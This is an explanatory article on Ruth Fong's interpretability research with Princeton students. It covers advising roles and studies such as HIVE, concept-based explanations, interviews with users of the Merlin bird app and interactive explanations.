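# Ruth Fong's work with Princeton students on interpretability and human-centered AI

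## Ruth Fong's role at Princeton and the students she works with

Ruth Fong is a computer scientist who has taught at Princeton University since 2021. She researches explainable AI (XAI, or interpretability), the study of how to make the outputs and workings of AI models understandable to people. She works mostly on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. If a vision model labels a photo "bobolink", an explanation might highlight the part of the bird that determined the label, or name the markings that counted towards it.

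With students and colleagues at Princeton, Fong has worked on HIVE, a test of whether explanations help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. She has also taken part in studies of what users of a bird-identification app want explained, of gender cues in image datasets, and of software that outlines fossils in pictures of rock. Much of this is human-centered AI, research that starts from the people who use a system or are affected by its results. Students led these projects, and several had a formal adviser other than Fong.

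Fong studied computer science at Harvard, then took a master's degree and a doctorate at Oxford. She finished her doctorate in engineering science in 2020, according to *Ruth Fong*, a profile by Princeton's Department of Computer Science. Before Princeton, she spent a year teaching computer science in middle and high school, she told Aldoubosh on *Brains, Black Holes, and Beyond*, a podcast from Princeton's student newspaper.

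Her doctoral thesis was about convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image to pick out patterns. With her supervisor, Andrea Vedaldi, she developed an algorithm that finds the region of a photo a prediction depends on by searching for the area that changes the model's output most when obscured. They also studied how a network spreads one visual concept, such as a texture or an object, over many filters. By 2020 she was also working on ways to measure whether people could understand the groups a network forms when it sorts images without labels. She and her students later continued to examine whether people can use what such methods produce.

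### A teaching post with time for research

Fong looked specifically for teaching jobs after Oxford. In *Ruth Fong*, another profile for the department, Schwarz (2022) counted her among 12 teaching faculty and described their post as "teaching + x". The teaching load is light enough to leave lecturers time for another academic pursuit of their choice. Fong uses that time to research bias in large datasets and accessible explanations of complex models.

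Teaching is still a large part of Fong's role. COS 126, the introductory computer science course, averaged 300 students a semester when Schwarz wrote, and about half of all Princeton undergraduates take it. Fong added an open-ended final project to the course. She has also taught COS 324, the introduction to machine learning. In April 2025 she received one of the engineering school's Excellence in Teaching Awards for COS 126. Engineering students choose the winners through their Engineering Council. According to Princeton Engineering's *Teaching awards honor excellence within and beyond the classroom* (2025), Christal Chen, the first-year student who presented the award, called Fong's class one of the most interactive she had been in. Chen was also Fong's academic advisee. Academic advising involves help with courses and settling in, and doesn't necessarily involve research.

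Fong's own research group is the Looking Glass Lab. In 2023–24 its other members were Adam Kelch, Sai Rachumalla and Indu Panigrahi. All its alumni up to then had worked there as undergraduates, six on senior theses and two on a summer project to build a visualization tool. The thesis topics went well beyond explaining AI models. Frelicia Tucker evaluated how well image generators transform hairstyles on Black women, Devon Ulrich studied the fairness of models for medical images, and two students worked on AI travel recommendations.

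The Visual AI Lab is a separate, larger group led by Olga Russakovsky, an associate professor in the same department. As of January 2026, its website listed ten PhD students, along with postdocs, master's students and an undergraduate. Fong was listed as one of three associated members. She told Aldoubosh that she brings expertise in explainable AI to the collaboration, while Russakovsky brings a record in machine learning fairness, the study of models that work worse for some groups of people than for others. Through the collaboration, Fong has also written papers with doctoral students; her own lab's list of alumni includes none.

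### Who advised whom

Some of the students who worked with Fong were formally Russakovsky's, which is easy to miss because so many of the papers came out of the two labs together. The main example is Sunnie S. Y. Kim, who was first author on three of the best-known papers. Kim started her PhD in 2020, before Fong arrived, and names Russakovsky as her adviser and Fong as one of several collaborators. Russakovsky's December 2024 CV also lists Kim and Vikram Ramaswamy as her doctoral students and Nicole Meister as her senior-thesis student.

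| Name | Level at the time | Formal adviser | Work shared with Fong | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunnie S. Y. Kim | PhD student, 2020–2025 | Olga Russakovsky | HIVE; studies of bird-app users; concept-based and interactive explanations | Research scientist, Apple (January 2026) |
| Vikram Ramaswamy | PhD student, degree 2023 | Olga Russakovsky | Concept-based explanations; HIVE; gender cues in datasets | Teaching faculty, Princeton (March 2026) |
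| Nicole Meister | Undergraduate, senior thesis 2022 | Olga Russakovsky | Gender cues in datasets; HIVE | PhD student, Stanford (2025) |
| Dora Zhao | Master's student, degree 2022 | Member of Russakovsky's lab | Gender cues in datasets | Started a PhD at Stanford in 2023 |
| Indu Panigrahi | Undergraduate, then master's student, 2025 | Fong for the senior thesis; Parastoo Abtahi and Fong for the master's | Fossil images; interactive explanations | Started a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2025 |
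| Devon Ulrich | Undergraduate, senior thesis 2023 | Fong, going by her lab's list of theses | A search tool for model features | Jane Street, a trading firm (2024) |

Most of the positions come from the Princeton Visual AI Lab's records of its former students. The latest evidence for Ulrich's position is the affiliation on Ulrich and Fong's workshop paper, *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (2024). *Nicole Meister*, a page from the science outreach organisation Wonderfest, listed Meister as a third-year PhD student in 2025. That fits the 2022 start date given by the Visual AI Lab, so Schwarz's profile probably dated Meister's graduation a year too early, to 2021.

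Records of Fong's role differ only for Panigrahi's master's thesis. The title page of Panigrahi (2025), *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?*, lists both Fong and Abtahi, who works on human-computer interaction, as advisers. Three months earlier, Princeton's Department of Computer Science, in *Indu Panigrahi will present "Interactivity x Explainability"* (2025), had announced her talk with Abtahi as adviser and Fong as reader, which usually means a second faculty member who assesses the thesis. Probably Abtahi was the adviser of record and Fong advised in practice. Panigrahi thanks both as advisers, and the Visual AI Lab also describes them that way.

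Day-to-day mentoring did not always follow formal advising roles either. Kim lists Meister (2020–2022) and Panigrahi (from 2024) among her research mentees. An undergraduate on one of these projects could therefore have a professor as adviser, a doctoral student as mentor and Fong as a senior co-author. Readers cannot tell who did what from the author lists alone.

### Junior papers and senior theses

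Several of the projects began as undergraduate work, which is unusually prominent at Princeton. Bachelor of Arts students write at least one junior paper, which is a third-year research project, and a longer senior thesis in their fourth year, as Ma (2021) explains in *Independent Work in Its Full Glory*. Computer science majors on the engineering track are the exception to the university's thesis rule. They must do a substantial independent project instead, according to *Computer Science Independent Research*, a page from Princeton's undergraduate research correspondents (PCUR). Some of them, including Panigrahi, still write a thesis.

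All of this needs a faculty adviser. *Advisers and Research Topics*, from Princeton's Department of Computer Science, describes two arrangements. Students can join a seminar, where a small group meets weekly with one adviser and comments on each other's projects, or they can work alone and arrange their own meetings with an adviser. The department encourages first-timers to join a seminar, and thinks working alone best suits students who are organised and already care about their project.

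Fong expects students to have taken COS 324 for AI projects, and COS 429 as well if the project involves computer vision. She offers to advise any project that overlaps enough with her interests or expertise, and her list of topics includes interpretability, fairness, course design and generative AI in education. The education topics have also led to publications. Princeton University's list of her papers, *Ruth Catherine Fong*, includes a February 2026 study of generative AI use and learning in an undergraduate machine learning course, with A. Khan as first author and Fong as last.

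### What Fong and her students have said

Fong told Schwarz that students "should feel ownership over their work and knowledge" when discussing the final projects in COS 126, where students choose what to build. She said that one of the most gratifying moments comes when a student has learned so much that they become the teacher. She was talking about coursework rather than research supervision, but in her account of the fossil project, the student also had a leading role. Panigrahi came to her with the problem, and a geoscientist, Adam Maloof, was already on board. Fong, who had no background in geoscience, advised on the computer vision. She gave Panigrahi most of the credit for the project's success when she described it to Aldoubosh.

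Fong's best-known advice, from the same interview, is to "find your village". She was asked what she would say to women in fields with few of them, and offered this as her version of the traditional advice to find mentors. She meant people who want you to do well, in work and outside it. Hers began with a women-in-computing group at college, whose members still support each other, but she added that the people in a village don't have to be like you, and that some of her best collaborators were men. She counts Russakovsky as part of her village at Princeton. The advice she repeats most often to undergraduates is that it is fine not to be perfect and fine to take a break.

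Meister told Schwarz that Fong's expertise in explainable AI gave the paper on gender cues a depth it would otherwise have lacked, and that Fong's passion for teaching had inspired her. Both remarks appear in a department profile that ends with an advertisement for teaching faculty, so it was unlikely to include criticism. But the first remark is specific, and it matches Fong's own account of what she brings to the collaboration.

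### Money and capacity

The Looking Glass Lab credits two funders, Princeton's engineering school and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also gave Fong a fellowship during her doctorate. Panigrahi lists each person's funding for one project. Fong contributed money from the engineering school's Innovation Fund, and she and Russakovsky both had support from Open Philanthropy. Russakovsky also had a National Science Foundation grant and a junior faculty award from Princeton, and Kim had a National Science Foundation fellowship. For that study, at least, the collaboration gave Fong and her student access to considerably more funding than her own grants provided.

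In 2023–24, Fong took on no new students for research, independent work or theses, and was not accepting anyone from outside Princeton. But a list updated in March 2026 by Princeton's Department of Computer Science lists her as available for independent work in both semesters of 2026–27 and for senior theses.

### Three kinds of explanation for one bird

Take the model that answers "bobolink" again. Panigrahi distinguishes three common ways to explain such an answer.

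A heatmap explanation lays colours over the photo, with the hottest on the regions that mattered most to the prediction. One way to make it is the masking method from Fong's doctoral work, which obscures parts of the bird to find the region whose loss most lowers the model's score for "bobolink". The heatmap doesn't show which feature of a region mattered. If the head is red, the reason could be the colour of the crown or the shape of the bill.

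A concept-based explanation lists named features with scores. In Panigrahi's example, "yellow crown" scores +2.7 towards "bobolink", and the list also includes "pointed wings" and "gray bill". Positive scores count towards the species and negative scores count against it. In many of these methods, the scores of the concepts present add up to approximately the model's own score. Someone has to choose and label the concepts beforehand, so the list cannot include a marking that nobody thought to name. These explanations also usually describe a whole species rather than a single photo, so the list for bobolinks can include a concept that isn't visible on the bird in a particular photo.

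A prototype-based explanation shows which parts of a new photo resemble patches from the model's training photos. The model collects important patches during training. Given a new photo, it finds the regions most similar to those patches and reports a similarity score for each match. For example, it might match the back of one bird's head to the back of another's. The viewer then has to judge whether the two patches are alike, and in what respect.

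All three identify what mattered to the prediction. None of them says why it mattered, a limit that Panigrahi notes for the whole family.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, when a second procedure, such as the masking method, probes the bird model from outside. This works on models that already exist, perhaps built with no thought of explaining them, but the explanation is a separate calculation and may misdescribe what the model did. An interpretable-by-design model avoids this problem by making the explanation part of how it computes the answer. It might first score concepts such as the crown, wings and bill, then compute the species from those scores alone. This requirement leaves less freedom in how to build the model.

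Heatmaps are mostly post-hoc explanations, prototypes are mostly used in models designed to be interpretable, and concepts are used in both. Fong works on both post-hoc explanations and interpretable models. But even an explanation that accurately shows how a model works may be too hard for a birder to follow, or so persuasive that the birder accepts "bobolink" when the bird is a sparrow.

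## Testing whether explanations help people spot a model's mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for both problems. HIVE stands for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, and Fong was the fourth of the paper's five authors. In HIVE, an explanation is useful if it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones. On her Princeton University page, Fong also requires that users can understand the explanation.

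Until then, researchers had mostly assessed heatmaps with automated tests, such as deleting the highlighted region and measuring how much the model's score changed, or checking whether the region overlapped the object in the photo. These tests involve no users and don't work for prototypes. Researchers also often showed a few example explanations to argue that a method was interpretable.

### The two tasks

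In the agreement task, participants see a photo with the explanation for one prediction and rate how confident they are that the prediction is correct. Guessing would be right half the time. This is close to how people normally see explanations, but a plausible explanation is easy to accept when there is nothing to compare it with. In the distinction task, participants compare explanations for four possible answers to the same photo and choose the correct answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

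Participants don't see the names of the classes they choose between. Some studies used photos of everyday objects, and if one of four heatmaps over a photo of a dog were labeled "dog", people could answer without looking at the heatmap. Names matter less for birds, since few people can tell 200 species apart, but the team left them out of the bird studies as well.

With the names hidden, a control group without explanations would have had no basis for its answers, so the team compared participants' scores with random guessing instead. The results can show that people believed wrong predictions while looking at explanations, but not how much of that belief the explanations caused.

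The team recruited 950 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for 19 studies of 50 people each. On average, participants rated their machine learning experience between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The studies covered four methods. GradCAM makes post-hoc heatmaps from a network's internal values. BagNet is an interpretable-by-design model that scores small regions of a photo separately and shows those scores in its heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both use prototypes, but ProtoPNet adds up similarity scores, while ProtoTree checks in sequence whether particular prototypes are present.

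### GradCAM on birds

In the agreement task, participants who saw GradCAM heatmaps believed 72.4% of the model's correct predictions and 67.2% of its incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to think the prediction is correct.

In the distinction task, participants chose the right species 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. A birder can't count on the higher accuracy because they don't know beforehand whether the model is right.

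The team also asked participants which of the four answers the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time. So the heatmaps gave people some idea of what the model had picked, but almost no help in finding the right species when the model was wrong.

| Method (birds) | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Right species chosen, model right | Right species chosen, model wrong |
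|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not reported |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not reported |

For all four methods, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The figure for each method is only approximate, because each study had only 50 participants and their scores varied widely. The team also says its setup was far from real use, and that an ideal test would involve bird experts or people who already use such a system.

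The computer-based tests were a poor substitute for asking people. For GradCAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a heatmap covered the object and how confident participants were in the prediction.

Participants still wanted explanations, even though these had barely helped them find errors. They would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was higher, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

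### The criticism that HIVE leaves too much out

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argued that HIVE didn't show participants how a prototype model works. ProtoPNet combines matches to prototypes from many species, giving some matches more weight than others. HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the activation values, which measure the strength of each match. Davoodi and colleagues also objected to the rectangles HIVE used to mark prototypes, because they can include parts of the photo that the model didn't use.

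Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations after pilot studies. ProtoPNet learned 2,000 bird prototypes, ten for each species. A full explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with their source photos, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. The team removed most of the technical detail and kept the matching image regions. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision points, which pilot participants found overwhelming, so participants in the main study saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves.

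This is a good reason to simplify, but it doesn't show that the activation values had to be removed. Davoodi and colleagues kept them in a simpler form, setting the strongest match at 100% and scaling the others relative to it. Participants then correctly guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions.

But those participants were guessing which class the model had chosen, not whether it was right, and someone could follow ProtoPNet's reasoning perfectly and still accept a wrong answer. Each prototype also came with a class number, so people could look for the number that appeared most often and nearest the top. The test used only photos for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision.

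The criticism therefore weakens HIVE's figures for ProtoPNet, because participants judged only part of ProtoPNet's explanation. It hardly affects the heatmap results, and Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE's tasks adequate for ProtoTree.

The two teams also agree that people's judgments of similarity differ from prototype models' similarity scores. In HIVE, the correlation between participants' ratings and ProtoTree's scores was 0.06. In the later study, people judged only about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar.

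### Concept lists and the images behind them

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), on which Fong is third author, examines a type of explanation that HIVE didn't test. Its human study uses HIVE's design.

Many concept-based explanations need a probe dataset, a set of images labelled with concepts such as "bed" or "sky". Researchers run the trained model on these images and look for concepts that tend to occur with each prediction. In one example, the explanation for "bedroom" gave "bed" +4.2 and "coffee table" −1.5, followed by 35 other concepts. The images usually aren't the ones the model learned from. Researchers mostly choose them because they have concept labels, and few such datasets exist.

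Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene-recognition model using two different probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The team also used a method that labels individual neurons, the small units inside a network, with the concept they respond to most. Of the 123 neurons labelled, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

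The team checked whether both labels could be right, since a neuron can respond to more than one concept, and found that the label from one dataset usually scored too low in the other to count. They suspect that the labels differ because the datasets' contents differ. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. The model was the same throughout, so a user who sees only one of the lists could easily mistake a feature of the probe images for a feature of the model.

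Second, the team found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a model recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower, those objects should be at least as easy to recognise as the room. The team scored how well a classifier finds images of each concept or class, adjusting for how common it is. The median score was 7.6% for the general concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. All five main concepts used to explain "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

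This suggests that some explanations list things that occur alongside a class rather than things the model uses to recognise it. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the scores for classes came from the fully trained model, while the scores for concepts came from a simple classifier that the team trained on the probe images.

For the third finding, the team gave 125 participants ten photos each and asked them to work out what the model had predicted. One group saw example photos from each class. The others saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present.

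| Explanation | Concepts in the photo that people recognised | Median time per photo | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | Not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists and missed more of what was in the photo. But they identified the model's prediction about equally often with 8 concepts as with 32, and only slightly more often than with example photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, while the methods they examined use 112 to 1,197. They based this limit on how well participants recognized the concepts and on what participants said they preferred.

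The team also recommends using probe images that resemble the training data and concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. Both recommendations are hard to follow without more labelled datasets. They tested each method in only one setting, so these effects could be larger or smaller for other models.

### ELUDE and UFO

A short, simple list is easier to read, but it may leave out much of what a model uses. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour. The same group built two methods that address this conflict between simplicity and faithfulness, and Fong co-authored both.

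*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first tries to reproduce a model's predictions with a weighted sum of as few labelled attributes as possible. It then measures what those attributes leave unexplained and adds a small set of unlabelled features from inside the network to cover it.

For a model that only separated indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes, such as sky, floor and tree, reproduced 95.7% of predictions. With 16 scene categories, attributes reproduced only 46.2%. Adding eight unlabelled features raised this to over 75%, close to the 78.0% the team estimated was possible with its probe images. Someone still has to work out what those features mean, though one seemed to respond to castle-like buildings.

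The team also tried ELUDE on a concept bottleneck model, which is designed to be interpretable and makes its predictions from concept scores. Using labelled bird attributes, ELUDE could reproduce only 29.4% of the model's predictions, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. The model's concept scores probably contain information beyond whether a marking is present, so a score named "yellow crown" may partly reflect something else.

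*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets users balance how faithful an explanation is to the model against how easy it is to understand. Users can make the explanation more faithful by having it match all of the model's class scores rather than only its final answer. They can make it easier to understand by treating each concept as present or absent, rather than as a probability or an unrestricted number.

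The paper reports a trade-off between the two aims. When UFO matched all the scores, unrestricted numbers came closest to the model in all three versions tested. When UFO matched only the final answer, the pattern was less regular, and present-or-absent concepts came closer than unrestricted numbers for the indoor–outdoor model.

The settings also changed which concepts appeared. With present-or-absent concepts, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when UFO matched all the scores, but cap, buffet and saucepan when it matched only the answer. Across the settings, two explanations of the same class typically shared only one or two of their top ten concepts.

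UFO defines understandability by the format of an explanation, so its results don't show what people would learn from one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested whether an explanation's faithfulness helps people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, they showed 200 participants line charts and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. A highlight marked the part of the chart that decided the answer, and the team shifted it away from that part by set amounts.

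When the highlight matched the deciding part exactly, participants were right 69.0% of the time. When it covered only 70% of that part, they were right 54.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result at 85% coverage was inconclusive. Some participants stayed near chance even when the highlight was exact.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

The Princeton results come from convolutional networks, but much of computer vision now uses vision transformers, which mix information from across the whole image. This mixing can make explanations less faithful. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, blanked out the parts of photos that explanations had credited for a prediction. Existing models still gave those parts 75–95% of their original credit, so most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photo.

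Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 33 people did versions of both HIVE tasks on birds. With GradCAM, participants in the distinction task chose the right species 49.0% of the time when the model was right and 32.0% when it was wrong. In the agreement task, they rejected 57.1% of wrong predictions, compared with 32.8% in HIVE. The team's own method had the highest score in the distinction task but was close to chance in the agreement task, and none of the four methods did well in both. The pilot was small and used different models from HIVE, so the difference in results may not mean much.

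Other researchers have also adapted HIVE. *DisParQ* (2026) includes a 120-person study with a HIVE-inspired task that measures how well people can predict a model's reasoning from its explanations.

A problem like the one in HIVE also appears outside image recognition. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice based on more than one type of data. Richer presentations changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. With one version, people followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8% with another, but they overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%.

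*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones using the visual explanations of a model that answers questions about documents and marks where it found the answer. People can probably check these explanations by reading the marked text, whereas a heatmap on a picture of a bird is hard to check without knowing about birds.

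Concept-based explanations can help too. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani (2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. People using concept bottleneck models could be more accurate than people working alone or with an AI that gave no explanation, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively worked with the model. The need for easily identified concepts fits the finding in *Overlooked Factors* that people miss many concepts, though Bogani's tasks had only two possible answers.

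Studies like these are still rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts for keywords and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 also used terms that suggested human testing, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their methods on people. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part.

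The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", and would have missed papers that used only that term. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five papers had evaluated its method with users.

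## What users want from explanations, and what interaction adds

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports what users of Merlin wanted the app to explain. Merlin is a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The Princeton group interviewed 20 active users in July and August 2022. Unlike the online workers who took part in HIVE, these users had a particular reason to identify birds. Fong was the fourth of the paper's five authors.

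### Twenty Merlin users and a set of mock-ups

The team advertised a screening survey in birding and conservation chat groups, on university channels and on Twitter. It then chose participants to cover all nine combinations of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI. Some had only recently taken up birding or didn't know that Merlin used AI, while others had watched birds for many years or worked with AI every day. Each combination had only one to three people, so the interviews can suggest differences between groups but not establish them.

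The team had no access to Merlin's models, so it made mock-ups of explanations. It started from three real Merlin answers. One was right, one was a mistake that experienced birders might also make (a marsh wren labelled as a house wren), and one was a mistake that people wouldn't make. For each answer, the team designed a heatmap, a list of concepts with scores, a set of prototype matches, and a set of whole training photos that the model supposedly rated most similar. The interviewers told participants that none of these showed how Merlin actually works.

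### Help with using the app

In a survey during the interview, participants said they were curious about almost everything, from the app's training data to how it would respond to a different photo. The interviewers then asked how much effort participants would make to find out. Many said they would read something if it was easy to find, but wouldn't go looking. One preferred not to "ruin the mystique". The main exceptions were three people who knew a lot about AI and three who were unusually keen on birds.

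All 20 participants wanted information that would help them use Merlin. Eight asked to see the app's confidence in an answer. Six wanted to know what it was good and bad at, and some had already tried to find out by playing it bird impressions or clipping a recording. Others wanted more detail to check, such as the moment in a recording when Merlin detected a particular species. The participants made these requests before seeing the mock-ups, so the mock-ups can't have prompted them.

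After seeing the mock-ups, 14 participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Seven would use them to decide when to believe the app, and four to learn how to give it better photos. One participant already picked side views and adjusted the contrast before uploading. Kim and colleagues call this collaboration with the app, and they hadn't expected so much interest in it. Heatmaps and similar photos didn't help much with this. One participant asked whether they would make anyone "take a different photo".

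Fourteen participants liked prototypes best. People liked that prototypes picked out particular parts of the bird, as birders do when they teach each other. Concept lists were popular for the same reason, although some birders found concepts such as "white body" too general and several people didn't know what the numbers in them meant. Ten participants thought the heatmaps were too coarse because they mostly highlighted the whole bird. Participants also complained that some prototypes matched the birds' feet, which rarely help to tell species apart.

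The team therefore suggested combining prototypes and concepts. Merlin would draw boxes on the user's photo, and tapping a box would show the matching prototype with a short description. Experts and users would help remove dull matches such as feet.

### Preference and better judgement

The interviews recorded what people liked and how they expected to use the explanations, but didn't measure how well people could tell right identifications from wrong ones with each type, so they don't show that explanations by parts work better. The team also designed the prototype matches itself, and HIVE found that a real model's matches often look wrong to people.

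An explanation that resembles a birder's reasoning could even make a wrong answer more convincing. Two participants raised this concern themselves. One thought a persuasive explanation of a mistake would harm people trying to learn, and the other thought users might "double down" on the wrong bird. The interviews are good evidence of what regular users would pay attention to. To find out which type of explanation improves their judgement, researchers would need to give Merlin users real explanations and a test like HIVE's.

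### Trusting the app but checking its answers

*Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports what participants said about trust. The two papers have the same authors and, according to a footnote, use the same interviews with 20 people, so their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation.

The paper treats trust as an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because you expect someone or something to do what you need. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a particular answer. Most participants thought Merlin was right at least nine times out of ten and said they trusted it, partly because of the Cornell Lab's reputation. But they didn't accept every answer. They checked answers by considering whether the species was common in the area, comparing their photo with the app's reference photos, looking for a bird they had only heard, or asking more experienced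 birders. Four participants disregarded answers they couldn't confirm.

Many of these checks require some knowledge of birds. Three beginners said they knew too little to judge how accurate the app was, including one who said it had been perfect "as far as I know". Explanations don't remove this difficulty. One expert noticed that the heatmap for the marsh wren had missed the bird's white eyebrow, a feature that house wrens lack. A beginner wouldn't know to look for the eyebrow, so explanations may be least useful to the people who most need help catching mistakes.

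Participants used Merlin whenever they had the chance, but were more cautious about imagined cases with higher stakes. When asked about a sick bird that a vet couldn't identify, some thought the app was worth a try. Others expected it to fail, because the bird would probably be young or hard to recognise, or because Merlin might not have learned from photos of sick birds. Kim and colleagues point out that participants often expected Merlin to struggle with the same birds that people do, although AI models can make quite different mistakes.

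The interviewees were reporting their own behavior, and all of them still used Merlin. People who had stopped using the app might have described it differently.

### Making explanations interactive

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people would get more from explanations they could manipulate. It began with three problems that earlier research had found in static explanations: they often contain too much information, users struggle to connect areas of a photo with named parts of a bird, and users cannot explore further. The team designed an interactive feature for each problem and tried all three features with heatmaps, concept lists and prototypes. Fong was the sixth of seven authors.

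Filtering gives users a slider that shows or hides parts of the explanation by importance. With overlays, users can point at a heatmap or prototype to see the name of the nearest bird part, or point at a concept to see where it is on the bird. Counterfactuals let users edit the bird through six menus, each of which controls one part and offers the original or one alternative, such as a solid or striped back. The photo changes to match, and the explanation and predicted species also change if the edit affects them.

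With a static version of each explanation, this made 12 mock-ups. Each of the 24 participants tried all 12, with a different bird photo each time. There were six participants for each combination of high or low experience with birds and high or low experience with machine learning. Participants explored each mock-up for about two minutes, then named the parts of the bird that mattered most and least according to the explanation. These tasks were meant to keep them engaged. The results are ratings, rankings, comments and behaviour, so they don't show whether any version helped people notice a wrong prediction.

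Participants preferred overlays to static displays, both in general and for learning about a new species. They also found it easier to connect the explanation to the photo with overlays than with any other version. Filtering had mixed results. Twelve people said having control made the explanations less overwhelming, but participants were more likely to say there was too much information with filtering than with static displays.

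### Why counterfactuals were both useful and overwhelming

Of the 24 participants, 20 found counterfactuals useful for understanding how the model reasoned and 12 found them overwhelming, so at least eight found them both. Panigrahi's thesis breaks the responses down by experience. All six participants with little experience of either birds or machine learning found counterfactuals useful, and five of them also found them overwhelming.

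The number of possible edits is part of the reason. Six menus with two settings each produce 64 different images, so looking at all of them in two minutes would leave less than two seconds for each. The edits can also interact. If a striped back changes the prediction only when the wing is also red, someone who changes both at once can't tell whether the back, the wing or the combination made the difference.

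In 61 of the 72 counterfactual trials, participants changed one part of the bird and changed it back before trying another. Trying all six parts this way takes seven images, the original and six single edits. This shows what each part does while the rest of the bird stays the same, but to see how parts work together, people would need some of the other 57 images.

Edits also helped some people understand the static explanations. Sixteen participants found the static concept lists confusing, and six of them, all experienced birders, used counterfactuals to work out what the lists meant. One changed the colour of a bird part, saw the bar graph update and realised that a line through a concept meant it wasn't in the photo.

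It is less clear whether people understood the model better. Participants rated how difficult it was to see why the model had produced each explanation, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions. A study of 24 people could easily miss a small difference. Because the explanations were mock-ups, the team also couldn't check whether the rules people thought they had discovered would hold for a real model.

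The paper makes three recommendations:

- Let users make only one edit at a time, so that they can see what caused each change.
- Limit the possible edits and their effects to a range that people can explore fully.
- Make the static view good enough to use by itself, so that interaction is optional.

Most participants already made one edit at a time, so limiting users to one would suit them. But the limit would prevent users from combining edits, and six participants particularly liked being able to turn the bird into another species. A limit that users could lift might be a better compromise.

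The study was a first step, and the team acknowledges its limits. Some participants wanted more than two minutes. All of them were affiliated with academia or research, and identifying birds is much less serious than a task like medical diagnosis. The versions also differed in ways other than interactivity. For example, filtered heatmaps lost their colour scale, which could have affected their ratings.

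Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interaction could reinforce confirmation bias. A user who believes that wing colour identifies the species could keep editing until an explanation seems to support that belief, then stop. Their study didn't test for this, but participants in the HIVE study believed most of the wrong predictions even with explanations they couldn't change.

### Kim's work on language models

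Kim has since turned to large language models, in work that Fong did not co-author. Kim, Q. Vera Liao, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and two others wrote a 2024 study of how people respond when a language model expresses uncertainty. Liao and Vaughan, then both at Microsoft Research, also worked with Kim and Russakovsky on a study published in 2025.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is about appropriate reliance, which means following an AI's output when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is overreliance, and ignoring a right one is underreliance. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

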